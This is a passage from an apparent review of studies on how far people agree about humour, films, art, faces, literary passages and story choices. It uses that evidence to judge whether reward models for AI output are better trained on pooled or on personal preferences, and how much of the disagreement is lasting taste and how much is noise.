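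Toplyn and Amir point out that the choice of writers hardly affected which texts came out as funniest, since the average ratings of the three selected writers and of all seven correlated at 0.95. Some of that correlation is automatic because the three are among the seven, but it still supports using the selected ratings as a standard for the average. However, 0.69 is not a fair estimate of how far joke writers agree, because it leaves out four writers whose judgements differed. Some of the difference was in how strictly the writers rated, which would not affect a preference model. Rank correlations, which ignore strictness, averaged 0.50 among all seven and 0.72 among the selected three.

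Toplyn and Amir also asked the writers to predict how funny typical American adults would find each text, rather than rate their own amusement. Two writers with opposite tastes could therefore give the same answer, especially as all seven had spent years hearing how studio audiences reacted to television jokes. About a quarter of the texts were also deliberately unfunny. For these, Toplyn and Amir had ChatGPT continue an everyday remark plausibly without making a joke.

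An external standard had an even stronger effect on ratings of stand-up comedy. Mittal, Jeevan and colleagues (2021), in *So You Think You're Funny?*, cut recordings of comedy shows into clips of about two minutes and added 128 clips of TED talks as unfunny examples. Three people rated all 1,055 clips, with instructions to judge only how much the audience laughed and to ignore their own sense of humour. Their ratings had an alpha of 0.63, which shows that people can agree about how much laughter they hear. After examining the clips with large disagreements, the researchers suspected that the raters had judged the content instead, such as jokes that relied on knowledge of a particular country or made fun of women.

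A Japanese study with no such standard found much less agreement. In *Human Judgment on Humor Expressions in a Community-Based Question-Answering Service*, Inoue (2012) asked 28 students to rate answers that a program had picked out from an online forum as probably humorous. In one example, a user complains that a computer keeps freezing during an online war game, and somebody answers that the computer must be a pacifist. The students worked on four separate batches, and Inoue presents results for the largest group, 13 students who rated answers to questions about love and relationships. They agreed on a few answers at the top and bottom of the scale and on little in between.

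Inoue concluded that the disagreement came from differences in the raters' personalities, not from noise. The data can't establish this, because no student rated the same answer twice. The rating scale was also a problem, because 0 meant that an answer wasn't intended to be humorous and 1 meant that it was intended to be but wasn't. Two equally unamused students could therefore give different ratings because they disagreed about the writer's intent.

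*HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) studied judgements closer to the choices that train a preference model. Three people compared 90 pairs of AI-written jokes, both about the same headline. No pair included an unfunny text that would have been easy to reject. Alpha was 0.42 for all three people and between 0.33 and 0.45 for two people at a time. For choices between two options, an alpha of 0.42 means that two people agreed about 71% of the time.

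An alpha for choices is not comparable with an alpha for ratings, because a choice shows which of two items a person prefers, but not by how much. Under the earlier assumption of normal distributions, two people whose ratings correlate at 0.42 would agree on 64% of choices, which gives an alpha of 0.28. Agreement on 71% of choices corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, three times the highest estimate from Rosenbusch and Visser's experiments.

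The choice of pairs probably explains some of this difference. More than half of the pairs compared jokes from AI models that ranked far apart on Ajayi and Mitra's leaderboard, so one joke was often likely to be better. The sample was also small, with three people and 90 pairs, so chance could have had a large effect. In *HumorGen* (2026), another study by Ajayi and Mitra, three people all picked the same joke in only 31.7% of 60 pairs. Random choices would produce this result 25% of the time. If every judgement picked a winner, two people agreed about 54% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14. *HumorGen* also reports an alpha of 0.41 for groups that included an AI judge, which is hard to reconcile with the low agreement among the people.

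### What raises and lowers agreement

The table shows how much these studies differ in what they asked and in the texts they included.

| Study | What people judged | Unfunny texts added or kept in | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castro and colleagues | Whether a tweet is meant as humour | Yes | 0.57 |
| Castro and colleagues | How funny it is | No | 0.16 |
| HaHackathon | How funny a text is | No | 0.12 |
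| Mittal and colleagues | How much an audience laughed | Yes | 0.63 |
| *JEST*, all seven writers | How funny Americans would find a text | Yes | 0.40 |
| *JEST*, three chosen writers | How funny Americans would find a text | Yes | 0.68 |
| *HumorRank* | Which of two jokes is funnier | No | 0.42 |

Adding texts that aren't jokes can raise agreement a great deal without any change in how people judge the jokes. Suppose that people's ratings of real jokes correlate at $\rho$ and have a variance of 1 once we remove rating habits. Now let a fraction $q$ of the texts be non-jokes that everyone rates $d$ points below the average joke. Shared differences between texts then have variance $(1-q)\rho + q(1-q)d^2$, while private taste and noise have variance $(1-q)(1-\rho)$. The new correlation is the first of these divided by their sum:

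$$\rho' = \frac{\rho + q\,d^2}{1 + q\,d^2}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.20, a quarter of the texts are non-jokes and $d$ is 2, the correlation rises to 0.60. A perfect pooled model would predict about 98% of choices between a joke and a non-joke, but only 65% of choices between two jokes. A developer who tested the model on a random mixture of jokes and non-jokes would get a misleadingly high score that depended mostly on how many non-jokes the test contained.

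Including non-jokes can also greatly raise an agreement coefficient. Ritchie and colleagues measured agreement on whether a text was a joke with kappa, which corrects for chance in much the same way as alpha. For the jokes alone, kappa was 0.015, even though two students would have agreed on about 92% of them. When nearly everyone calls every text a joke, chance alone would produce almost that much agreement. Adding one type of non-joke raised kappa to 0.83.

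People also agree more about dull material, even when it is supposed to be funny. *We Are Humor Beings* (2015), a study of cartoon scenes, found more agreement on scenes that were clearly not funny than on funny ones. When people compare real jokes, they agree more if the jokes are further apart in quality. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025), five experts judging captions for New Yorker cartoons agreed 77% of the time when a crowd had ranked one caption 10th and the other 1,000th, but only 68% of the time when the ranks were 30th and 300th.

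Genre matters too, though its effect is hard to separate from that of quality. Puns might leave less room for taste, since a pun either works or doesn't. In *AmbiPun* (2022), raters of computer-generated puns had an average kappa of 0.55 on whether the pun succeeded, 0.48 on how funny it was and 0.40 on whether the sentence was coherent. But the sentences came from several systems and some failed as puns, which would raise agreement on funniness, as including other unfunny texts does. In *ExPUNations* (2022), which used texts from existing collections, raters agreed moderately on whether a text was a joke and less on how funny it was, much like the raters of tweets.

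Excluding raters can remove careless ratings, but it can also remove real differences in taste. Castro and colleagues began each session with three tweets that had obvious answers and discarded the labels of anyone who got one wrong. This raised alpha for funniness only from 0.14 to 0.16, so obvious carelessness explains little of the disagreement. Inoue suggested removing two students whose ratings differed most from the others', which would also raise agreement, but a student with an unusual sense of humour would look the same as a careless one. A preference model trained on the remaining ratings would appear more accurate because the data would no longer include the people it served worst.

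Agreement also falls as an assistant gets better at telling jokes. Suppose again that ratings of jokes correlate at 0.20, and that an assistant has learned to avoid every joke with below-average shared appeal. If shared appeal follows a normal distribution, its variance among the remaining jokes is 36% of the original, while the variance from private taste and noise is unchanged. The correlation drops to 0.08, and a perfect pooled model's accuracy on choices between two jokes falls from 65% for the full set to about 59% for the remaining ones. Pooled training is therefore more useful for eliminating bad jokes than for choosing between good ones.

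## How far people agree about films, stories and images

Films make a useful comparison with jokes because most people have seen many of the same ones. In *Strikingly Low Agreement in the Appraisal of Motion Pictures* (Projections, 2017), Pascal Wallisch and Jake Whritner had 3,204 people rate the films they had seen from a list of 209. The films came out between 1985 and 2004 (Sloat, *Why Rotten Tomatoes Scores and Critics Reviews of Movies Clash*), and each person rated about 50 (Washington Square News, *Don't Judge a Film by its Rating*, 2017).

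Wallisch reports in The Creativity Post's *Predicting Movie Taste* that the average correlation between two viewers' film ratings was 0.26. That is above our estimates of 0.10 to 0.20 for jokes and below the 0.40 for the beauty of photographs. On a scale from 0 to 4 stars, two viewers of the same film differed by 1.25 stars on average. This gap overstates the difference in taste because it also includes differences in rating habits.

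People also choose which films to see. If they mostly avoid films they expect to dislike, the ratings leave out many films they would have agreed were bad, which lowers the correlation. Pairs of viewers who had seen more of the same films tended to agree more, up to about 100 films, according to New York University's press release, *Our taste in movies is highly idiosyncratic* (2017). This may be because people with similar tastes choose the same films.

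### What critics and crowds can predict

Wallisch and Whritner also collected ratings from 42 critics and rating sites and checked how well each predicted what an ordinary viewer would like. On average, a critic predicted no better than another randomly chosen viewer. The best predictor was the average rating on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where members of the public rate films. Rotten Tomatoes, which combines critics' reviews, did much worse. The table converts the correlations into correct choices between two films, using the same formula as before.

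| Basis for predicting a viewer's taste | Correlation | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Another viewer | 0.26 | 58% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.33 | 61% |
| IMDb average | 0.49 | 66% |
| Perfect pooled model | 0.51 | 67% |

Without any information about a viewer, the crowd's average on IMDb predicts their ratings nearly twice as well as another viewer does. But it has almost reached the limit for a perfect pooled model, which is √0.26, or about 0.51. A better average would still get a third of choices wrong, and only information about the viewer could reduce the errors further.

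The Rotten Tomatoes result shows that it matters whose ratings are averaged. Critics agreed with one another more than ordinary viewers did (0.39), and Rotten Tomatoes predicted a critic's ratings at 0.55. Averaging cancels each critic's peculiar tastes but keeps the tastes that critics share with one another and not with the public. Some of the gap may also arise because the Rotten Tomatoes score is the percentage of favourable reviews, which ignores how much each critic liked the film. A developer who pools the choices of expert labelers likewise risks learning tastes that users don't share.

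A few people in the sample, whom the press release calls "superpredictors", predicted other viewers' ratings as well as the best crowd averages did. In our terms, their ratings reflect almost only shared taste, so each of them is close to a perfect pooled model.

Wallisch advises film-goers to look for a "movie twin", someone who shares their taste and has seen films they haven't. This is the simplest form of personalisation, and it needs a lot of data. Suppose 3,000 people have each rated the same 50 films as you, and each has a true correlation with you of 0.26. By chance, the best match would appear to correlate with you at about 0.65, but would predict your taste in other films no better than any of the others. Matching viewers to a cluster of similar people, as Wallisch says Netflix does, reduces this problem because a cluster's average is less noisy than one person's ratings.

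### Faces, landscapes and works of art

Agreement about images depends heavily on what they show. In *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* (Isik and Vessel, 2019), 50 people watched 15 clips of dance and 15 of landscapes, each 30 seconds long, and rated how intense their aesthetic experience of each clip was. They did this twice, with a break of about 15 minutes. Isik and Vessel correlated each person's ratings with the average ratings of the other participants, then compared the results with figures for still images from *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018).

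These are correlations with a group's average, so they are higher than correlations between pairs of people. Squaring them gives a rough, slightly low estimate of the pairwise correlation.

| Material | Correlation with the rest of the group | Approximate pairwise correlation | Choices the group's average would predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 0.85 | 0.72 | 82% |
| Photographs of landscapes | 0.60 | 0.36 | 70% |
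| Landscape clips | 0.39–0.54 | 0.15–0.29 | 63–68% |
| Architecture | 0.38–0.40 | 0.14–0.16 | 62–63% |
| Dance clips | 0.31–0.43 | 0.10–0.18 | 60–64% |
| Artworks | 0.31 | 0.10 | 60% |

The 0.31 for artworks converts to a pairwise correlation of only about 0.10, compared with 0.26 for films, so people agree much less about artworks than about films. One scoring function would satisfy most people most of the time for faces, but would do only moderately better than guessing for artworks. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this difference, because Vessel and colleagues found that people repeated their own ratings about equally consistently for every kind of image.

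The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018), where Vessel worked, suggests that people agree about faces and landscapes because these matter to nearly everyone. Across cultures, people tend to prefer symmetrical faces, and landscapes with open views and water. Art and buildings have no such clear relevance for most people, so they have no shared reason to like the same ones. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* reports the same contrast between natural subjects and abstract images.

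Two findings fit this explanation less well. People agreed less about videos of landscapes than about photographs of them. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* found that listeners' tastes also varied greatly for the human voice, a natural subject. In that study, 22 classical singers performed melodies as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and spoke the words in two ways. Perhaps people's tastes differ over performance and camera work as they do over art.

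How a study selects its items may affect agreement as much as their subject does. Isik and Vessel chose dance and landscape clips that had divided viewers about equally in a pilot study, so the modest difference in agreement between the two kinds of clip is partly a result of that choice. They also picked only artistic clips, which probably left out dull ones that everyone would have rated low.

In one part of the experiment, people turned a dial to show how much they were enjoying a clip from moment to moment. At some points, enjoyment rose for some viewers and fell for others. Two viewers who gave a clip the same overall rating may therefore have liked different parts of it. A preference model that gives each output one score cannot represent that difference, though it would matter when an assistant decides what to change.

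### LiteraryTaste: personal and collective predictions

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) collected choices between short literary texts, which are closer to what an assistant writes. Sixty readers each compared 100 pairs of passages. The passages were about 150 words long and came from old and modern fiction, poetry, online stories and AI-written texts. Three readers judged each pair, so there were 2,000 pairs in all.

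Readers agreed only slightly, with an average kappa of 0.14. For choices between two texts, this means that two readers agreed about 57% of the time. Under our usual assumption of normal distributions, this corresponds to a pairwise correlation of about 0.22, which is between our estimates for jokes and the figure for films. This estimate is rough, partly because readers could also answer that they were unsure.

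On the whole, the readers liked suspense and vivid sensory detail and disliked repetition and fragmented sentences. When a pair contained one AI-written text and one human-written text, only six of the 60 readers chose the human text more often. The comparison may have favoured the AI texts because they were complete passages on a given topic, while many of the human texts were random excerpts from longer works.

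Chung and colleagues then trained models to predict the choices. Their best personal models were right 75.8% of the time and their best collective model 67.7%. The two figures measure different things, so the eight-point gap between them can't be taken as an advantage for personal models.

To build a personal model, the researchers trained a small language model on 90 of one reader's choices and tested it on the other ten. They did this ten times for each reader, so that every choice was tested once. They trained the collective model on the majority votes of the three readers on about 1,800 pairs and tested it on the majority votes on the other 200. They did not test it on individual readers' choices.

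A model of shared taste can predict a majority vote more easily than an individual choice, because some of the three readers' private taste and noise cancels out. With a pairwise correlation of 0.22, a perfect pooled model would predict about 71% of majority votes but only about 65% of individual choices. We therefore disagree with Chung and colleagues' conclusion that collective preferences are harder to model. Their collective model's accuracy of 67.7% was close to the 71% limit. OpenAI's o4-mini did about as well without seeing any of the readers' choices.

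The 75.8% is also probably too high. During training, the researchers tested the personal model after each of ten passes through the data and kept the best test result. If they did this separately for every set of ten choices, luck could have raised the score substantially. A program that guessed at random on ten choices, and did so ten times, would average 74% correct on its best attempt. Successive passes produce similar models, so the real inflation must be smaller than this example suggests. The same procedure inflates the collective score much less, because luck has less effect on a test of 200 pairs.

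Two simpler models from the same study allow a fairer comparison on individual choices.

| Model | What it learned from | What it predicted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned personal model | 90 choices by one reader | That reader's other choices | 75.8% |
| Fine-tuned collective model | Majority votes on 1,800 pairs | Majority votes on other pairs | 67.7% |
| Simple personal model | 90 choices by one reader | That reader's other choices | 62.4% |
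| Shared model with survey answers | Choices by 54 readers | Other choices by the same readers | 62.4% |

The simple personal model was a logistic regression, and the researchers did not pick its best result from several passes. The shared model adjusted its weights for each reader using their answers to a survey about reading habits and tastes. It correctly predicted 63.4% of choices by readers who were not in its training data, so it had probably learned mostly shared taste. The two models tied, and both scored slightly below our estimate of the most a pooled model could achieve.

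The fine-tuned personal models may still have learned something more, since they could pick up patterns that a logistic regression would miss. But LiteraryTaste does not establish that personal models have an advantage over a pooled one. Showing that would require training a pooled model without survey answers, testing it on the same individual choices, and using choices outside the test set to decide when to stop training.

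### Rushes: choosing what happens next

*Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026) records what people chose while playing for fun. Volunteers from Microsoft's Xbox testing programme played six games with stories written by GPT-4o. At each turning point, players usually picked one of four ways to continue the story. The dataset contains 44,226 choices by 8,167 players.

Xu and colleagues trained models on the first 80% of each player's choices and tested them on the rest, 8,293 in all.

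| Basis for predicting a choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25.4% |
| GPT-5, without the player's history | 30.9% |
| GPT-5, with the player's history | 34.2% |
| Most popular option among players | 36.4% |
| Personal model | 37.7% |

These percentages come from choices among four options, so they are not comparable with the ones for choices between two texts. Predicting the most popular option was right often enough to show that players shared some preferences, but it was wrong for nearly two thirds of choices. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these errors don't prove that players had lasting tastes of their own. A player might choose to fight in one scene and negotiate in the next because the situation had changed, or just to see what would happen.

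The personal model is better evidence, because it predicted choices from patterns in each player's earlier ones. But it made only about 110 more correct predictions out of 8,293 than predicting the most popular option did, and the confidence intervals overlap. Its lead came from people who had played only one game, for whom it was right 38.4% of the time, against 35.2% for the most popular option. For those who had played two or more, who should have been easier to model, it did slightly worse, at 36.8% against 37.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that keen players may explore options they would not usually pick. The personal model's lead may also have come partly from better estimates of which options are popular in general.

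The personal model was right 38.9% of the time when a player had already made choices in the same game, but only 29.1% when all the earlier choices came from other games. Most of this drop can be explained by how far the player had got in the game, so it is weak evidence that taste does not carry over from one game to another. Players with no history in a game are at or near its beginning, where everyone's choices are harder to predict. Guessing the most popular option was right only about 30% of the time at the first turning point, compared with 42% at the fifth.

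GPT-5's results are weak evidence about whether language models can learn a player's taste, because guessing the most popular option relied on other players' votes on the same options, which GPT-5 didn't have. No such votes exist for a story that an assistant has just written. Knowing the player's history did raise GPT-5's accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, and newer models might use that history better.

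Xu and colleagues also argue that players' choices were far from random. Their evidence is entropy, a measure of how evenly votes are spread, which averaged 1.04 across turning points and would be 1.39 if all four options were equally popular. But entropy is also lower when there are few votes. With five votes at a turning point, it would average 1.01 even if every player chose at random. Turning points deep in a branching story may have few visitors, so the successful predictions are stronger evidence of shared taste than the entropy is.

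### How seeing other people's ratings creates agreement

People also agree more when they know what others think. Wimer and Beins tested this in *Expectations and Perceived Humor* (2008). According to Bennett's *Feedback matters for getting the joke*, they gave students jokes and told them that other people had found the jokes horribly unfunny, not funny, very funny or hysterically funny. Another group heard nothing about other people's opinions.

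The two moderate descriptions shifted the students' ratings in the expected direction, according to Ithaca College's *Dave Wimer '99 and Barney Beins Publish Article on Expectations of Humor*. Students who heard the two extreme descriptions rated the jokes much like students who had heard none. This may be because students without any cue found every joke only moderately funny, as Indiana Public Media's *A Knee-Slapper* (2019) reports, so a claim that a joke was hilarious would have been hard to believe. A comedian's reputation can have a similar effect. In experiments by Johnson and Mistry (2013), reported in *The effect of joke-origin-induced expectancy on cognitive humor*, naming a comedian influenced people's ratings of jokes, but the effect depended on the comedian.

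The Music Lab experiment tested what happens when such influence builds up over thousands of people. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 visitors to a website listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", and visitors saw only the downloads from their own world.

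Downloads were more concentrated on a few hits in every world than among visitors who chose independently. The effect was stronger in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. The Gini coefficient is 0 when every song is equally popular and close to 1 when one song gets all the downloads. It averaged 0.51 in the second version's worlds, compared with 0.20 among independent visitors.

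But different worlds had different hits. In the second version, a song's share of downloads differed by 1.3 percentage points on average between two worlds, compared with 0.4 points between two random halves of the independent visitors. The average share was only 2.1%. The songs most popular with independent visitors rarely did badly and the least popular rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Someone who studied a single world would have seen strong agreement and could easily have mistaken it for shared taste.

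Knowing what others chose can affect which items people try as well as how much they like them. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the Music Lab data and concluded that download counts influenced which songs visitors played, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Their evidence is indirect. A simulation in which the counts affected only the choice of what to play closely reproduced the inequality and unpredictability of the real markets. In Wimer and Beins's experiment, by contrast, everyone read the jokes, so the cues must have changed either how funny the students found them or what they were willing to report.

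False information can have the same effect. *Leading the Herd astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 people, reversed the songs' popularity counts, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes a similar experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on more than 100,000 comments on a website. Comments that started with one artificial up-vote attracted more up-votes. An artificial down-vote attracted more down-votes, but also enough extra up-votes to cancel them out.

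The rating formula shows why agreement can rise within a group and fall between groups. Suppose people's private ratings have a variance of 1, leaving out rating habits, and a pairwise correlation of $r$. Now show everyone in a group the same popularity counts, and let these shift everyone's rating of an item by the same amount. If the shifts have variance $v$ across items and are unrelated to the items' appeal, the correlation between two people is

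$$r_{\text{same group}} = \frac{r+v}{1+v}, \qquad r_{\text{different groups}} = \frac{r}{1+v}$$

If $r$ is 0.20 and $v$ is 0.25, the correlation rises to 0.36 within a group but falls to 0.16 between groups that saw different counts. The average rating from one large group would predict about 70% of its members' choices between two items, but 60% of the choices of someone who had not seen the counts. An average of private ratings would predict 65% of that person's choices.

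Early votes may affect preference models trained on votes from public websites, including several reward models for creative writing. Many of these sites display the votes so far, and voters may never see posts that did badly at first. If early luck decides which posts succeed, it adds noise that a model can partly average out over many posts. But if a feature such as a catchy title reliably wins early votes, a model could learn to reward that feature much more than readers would if they judged each post privately.

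The same influence can affect film ratings. Wallisch and Whritner's participants rated films that were more than ten years old, and many participants must have known the films' reputations. Some of the 0.26 correlation may come from knowing what other people thought. If so, viewers' independent tastes have even less in common.

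## Whether disagreement is lasting taste or passing noise

Low agreement can come from noise, which no model can learn, as well as from private taste, so it does not by itself show that personal models would help. Suppose two people's ratings of the same jokes correlate at 0.20 after removing differences in rating habits, so that a perfect pooled model would correctly predict 65% of choices between two of the jokes. If the other 80% of the variance were all noise, a perfect personal model would also predict 65%. If 30% were private taste and 50% noise, it would predict 75%. *The Relative Importance of Joke and Audience Characteristics in Eliciting Amusement* found that the person-by-joke interaction was the largest source of variance, but this interaction combines private taste with noise, so its size does not show which case holds.

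### What a second session adds

In the invented joke table, Ana gave joke A one point more than her rating habit and the joke's shared appeal predicted. She may like that kind of joke, or she may have been in a good mood. Suppose she rates it again a week later. Her leftovers in the two sessions are

$$d_{ij1} = p_{ij} + e_{ij1}, \qquad d_{ij2} = p_{ij} + e_{ij2}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is her private taste and the two $e$ terms are noise. If the noise in one session is unrelated to the noise in the other, then across many people and jokes

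$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = \sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_e, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(d_1, d_2) = \sigma^2_p$$

One session reveals only the sum of the two variances. A second session reveals private taste separately, and subtraction gives the noise.

Noise can look like lasting taste in this calculation if people remember their first ratings and repeat them. A longer gap between sessions reduces this problem, but it also gives people's tastes more time to change, and that change may look like noise. Three or more sessions help separate the two, because noise alone lowers the correlation between any two sessions equally, while gradual change lowers it more for sessions that are further apart.

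The psychologist Hönekopp proposed a measure called the beholder index, which is the share of lasting taste that is private:

$$b = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_s}$$

The index is 0 if people's lasting tastes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The formula does not include noise, so the index can be high even when most of the variance in ratings is noise.

### Paintings and faces

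Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, then rate them all again a week later. About half of the women rated the pictures by their own taste. For the paintings, the variance was 0.460 for shared appeal, 1.342 for private taste and 0.653 for noise. The beholder index is therefore

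$$b = \frac{1.342}{1.342 + 0.460} = 0.74$$

Ratings by two different women correlated at about 0.2 for paintings and 0.36 for faces. When the same woman rated the paintings again a week later, her two sets of ratings correlated at 0.71. Leaving out rating habits, noise made up about a quarter of the variance for paintings and a fifth for faces. The low agreement about paintings therefore came mostly from lasting differences in taste.

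The other women had to rate each picture as people in general would. For faces, their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the average ratings of the women who followed their own taste. For paintings, the correlation was only 0.64, although both averages were reliable (0.92). Two women guessing at general taste in paintings agreed no better than two women going by their own taste. A developer who tells labelers to judge for the average user may therefore get a poor estimate of average taste where people's tastes differ most.

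In Kramer and colleagues' study of strangers' faces, people's ratings of gender correlated at 0.87 with their own repeat ratings and 0.79 with other people's. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. These figures imply that private taste makes up 9% of lasting judgement for gender (0.08/0.87) and 40% for dominance (0.25/0.62). Kramer and colleagues calculated higher beholder indices, 0.21 and 0.55. A likely reason is that some people use the whole rating scale and others stay near the middle. Two such people can rank every face in the same order, but their difference in spread still counts as private taste in the index. It does not affect the correlation. Only ten people rated each trait. They gave both ratings in one sitting, so memory may have raised their agreement with themselves.

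The index also varies with the items. In *Warm, lively, rough?*, Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020) asked 100 students to rate three abstract artworks twice, at least two days apart. The index was 0.86 for how much they liked the works and 0.34 for how warm or cold the works seemed, so people can agree on how warm a painting seems and still differ in how much they like it. In a repeat with 50 new people, the figures were 0.85 and 0.41. But the index for how happy or sad the works seemed fell from 0.41 to 0.21, and Specker and colleagues advise using the index only to tell whether private or shared judgement is the larger part. They had also chosen fairly similar artworks, which reduces differences in shared appeal and so raises the index.

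### Hearing the same joke again

Hollingworth's *Judgments of the Comic* (1911) reports the most thorough retest of how people judge jokes. Ten women studying psychology sorted 39 jokes into ten piles, from funniest to least funny, five times, a week apart.

On average, a student's placement of a joke was about 2.2 piles away from the group's mean placement. Her own five placements of a joke differed from their mean by only about 0.8 piles for jokes she put near the top or bottom, and by about 1.4 piles for jokes nearer the middle. Variances depend on the squares of these distances, and 1.4 squared is about 40% of 2.2 squared. More than half of the students' disagreement therefore seems to have lasted from week to week, though some of what lasted was rating habit.

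The jokes also became less funny over the five weeks, with the average joke falling by about two thirds of a pile. Some kinds fell faster than others, so puns, sharp retorts and caricatures moved down the order, while naive remarks and accidents that people bring on themselves moved up. Hollingworth explained that a pun has to mislead the listener, which it can't do once the listener knows the ending, whereas a ridiculous accident stays ridiculous. About half of the jokes kept roughly the same place in the order.

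Any such change in the order counts as noise in a retest, although this part of it was shared and fairly predictable. Retests may therefore understate how consistent people's taste in new jokes is. An assistant that rarely repeats jokes needs to predict only the first reaction. One that repeats them more often should especially avoid repeating puns.

Modern retests of individual jokes are rare. Rosenbusch and Visser invited people back to rate the same ten jokes again, and 407 did so, most of them four to seven days later. The correlation of 0.49 between their first and second ratings appears to include rating habits, which we need to subtract. We estimated earlier that shared appeal accounts for at most 9% of the variance in this experiment and habits for at least 14%. If we treat those limits as the actual values, private taste accounts for about 26% and noise for 51%. The beholder index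 is then 26/35, or 0.74, the same as for abstract paintings, but the joke ratings are much noisier.

Rosenbusch and Visser treated the retest figure as a ceiling on how well any model could predict a rating, and reported that their best model, which explained 34% of the variance, had passed it. That can be true only if they squared the retest correlation, which gives 24%. But 24% is the share of variance in one rating that the other explains, and both ratings contain noise. A model that captured all of a person's lasting reactions could explain 49%, so their model could still be improved.

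The table compares the most that pooled and personal models could achieve for each kind of judgement. We again assume normal distributions, and we leave out rating habits. The figures for attractiveness and paintings come from the variances that Leder and colleagues found, and those for jokes are our rough estimates.

| Judgement | Agreement with another person | Agreement with oneself | Perfect pooled model | Perfect personal model |
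|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face | 0.79 | 0.87 | 85% | 88% |
| Attractiveness of a face | 0.50 | 0.79 | 75% | 85% |
| Dominance of a face | 0.37 | 0.62 | 71% | 79% |
| Liking of abstract paintings | 0.19 | 0.73 | 64% | 83% |
| Funniness of jokes | 0.10 | 0.41 | 60% | 72% |

People agree less about jokes than about paintings, yet a perfect personal model would gain about 12 percentage points for jokes and 19 for paintings. The rest of the disagreement about jokes is noise, which even a perfect model could not predict.

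A person's taste for a kind of joke is probably steadier than their reaction to a single joke. The 3WD is a humour test that scores people on how funny they find jokes with a clear resolution, nonsense jokes and sexual jokes. *TestCat 3WD*, a catalogue entry for the test, reports retest correlations between 0.54 and 0.85 for these scores, with a median of 0.73. Averaging over many jokes removes much of the noise, but it doesn't remove the effect of a person's habit of rating everything high or low. A personal model that learns how much a user likes nonsense jokes can benefit from the same averaging, but only after it has seen many of the user's reactions.

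### Changing one's mind about AI outputs

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports the clearest retest of choices between AI answers, though it is small. Ten people repeated 68% of their choices after three days. They repeated 74% of the choices where they had first called an answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. With only 75 pairs, the overall figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. It may also be low because people could answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change.

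If we treat the 68% as agreement between two forced choices, it corresponds to a retest reliability of about 0.54, and a perfect personal model would be right about 76% of the time. We can't tell how much better that is than a pooled model, because each person judged only answers to their own questions.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for accidental retests in existing data. They found 683 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores out of 100 for chatbots' answers, in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. But for the median person, they differed by that much in more than half of cases, so a few consistent people with many repeats probably lowered the overall rate.

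Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in which the prompt and answer were identical but the scores differed by at least 15 points. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the cases do not show how often people change their minds. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classify 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", in which people had no real preference but had to give a score, so there was no preference for either a pooled or a personal model to learn.

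Some of these differences may arise because PRISM showed people up to four answers side by side. A plain greeting may deserve a higher score next to three poor replies than next to three good ones. Ratings would also look inconsistent if someone scored one whole conversation more generously than another, but this would not affect any choice between answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, not ratings of AI outputs. They compared 100 people's ratings of seven pairs of similar prompts, and the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases. This figure overstates inconsistency, because in four of the pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. For the three pairs whose prompts meant the same thing, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

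The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so inconsistency in these ratings did not simply average out. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores may be automatic, since the scores of someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 can't vary much. But if careless raters lean in one direction, pooling more of them will not remove the error.

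A larger, better-designed retest covered a different subject. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants made 60 choices per session, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, on average between 6% and 20% of answers to a repeated comparison went against the person's usual choice. If everyone were equally inconsistent, two answers by the same person to the same comparison would differ roughly 11% to 32% of the time. The upper end matches the 32% of choices that changed in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

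People changed their answers more often when the two patients were closely matched by the person's own standards, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. But not all the changes looked like noise. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and two models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Some people had moved to a simpler rule that used fewer facts about the patients. For people whose answers and rules were both unstable, the models' errors increased over time. A personal model for such a user would need to give recent choices more weight, which would leave it with less data to learn from.

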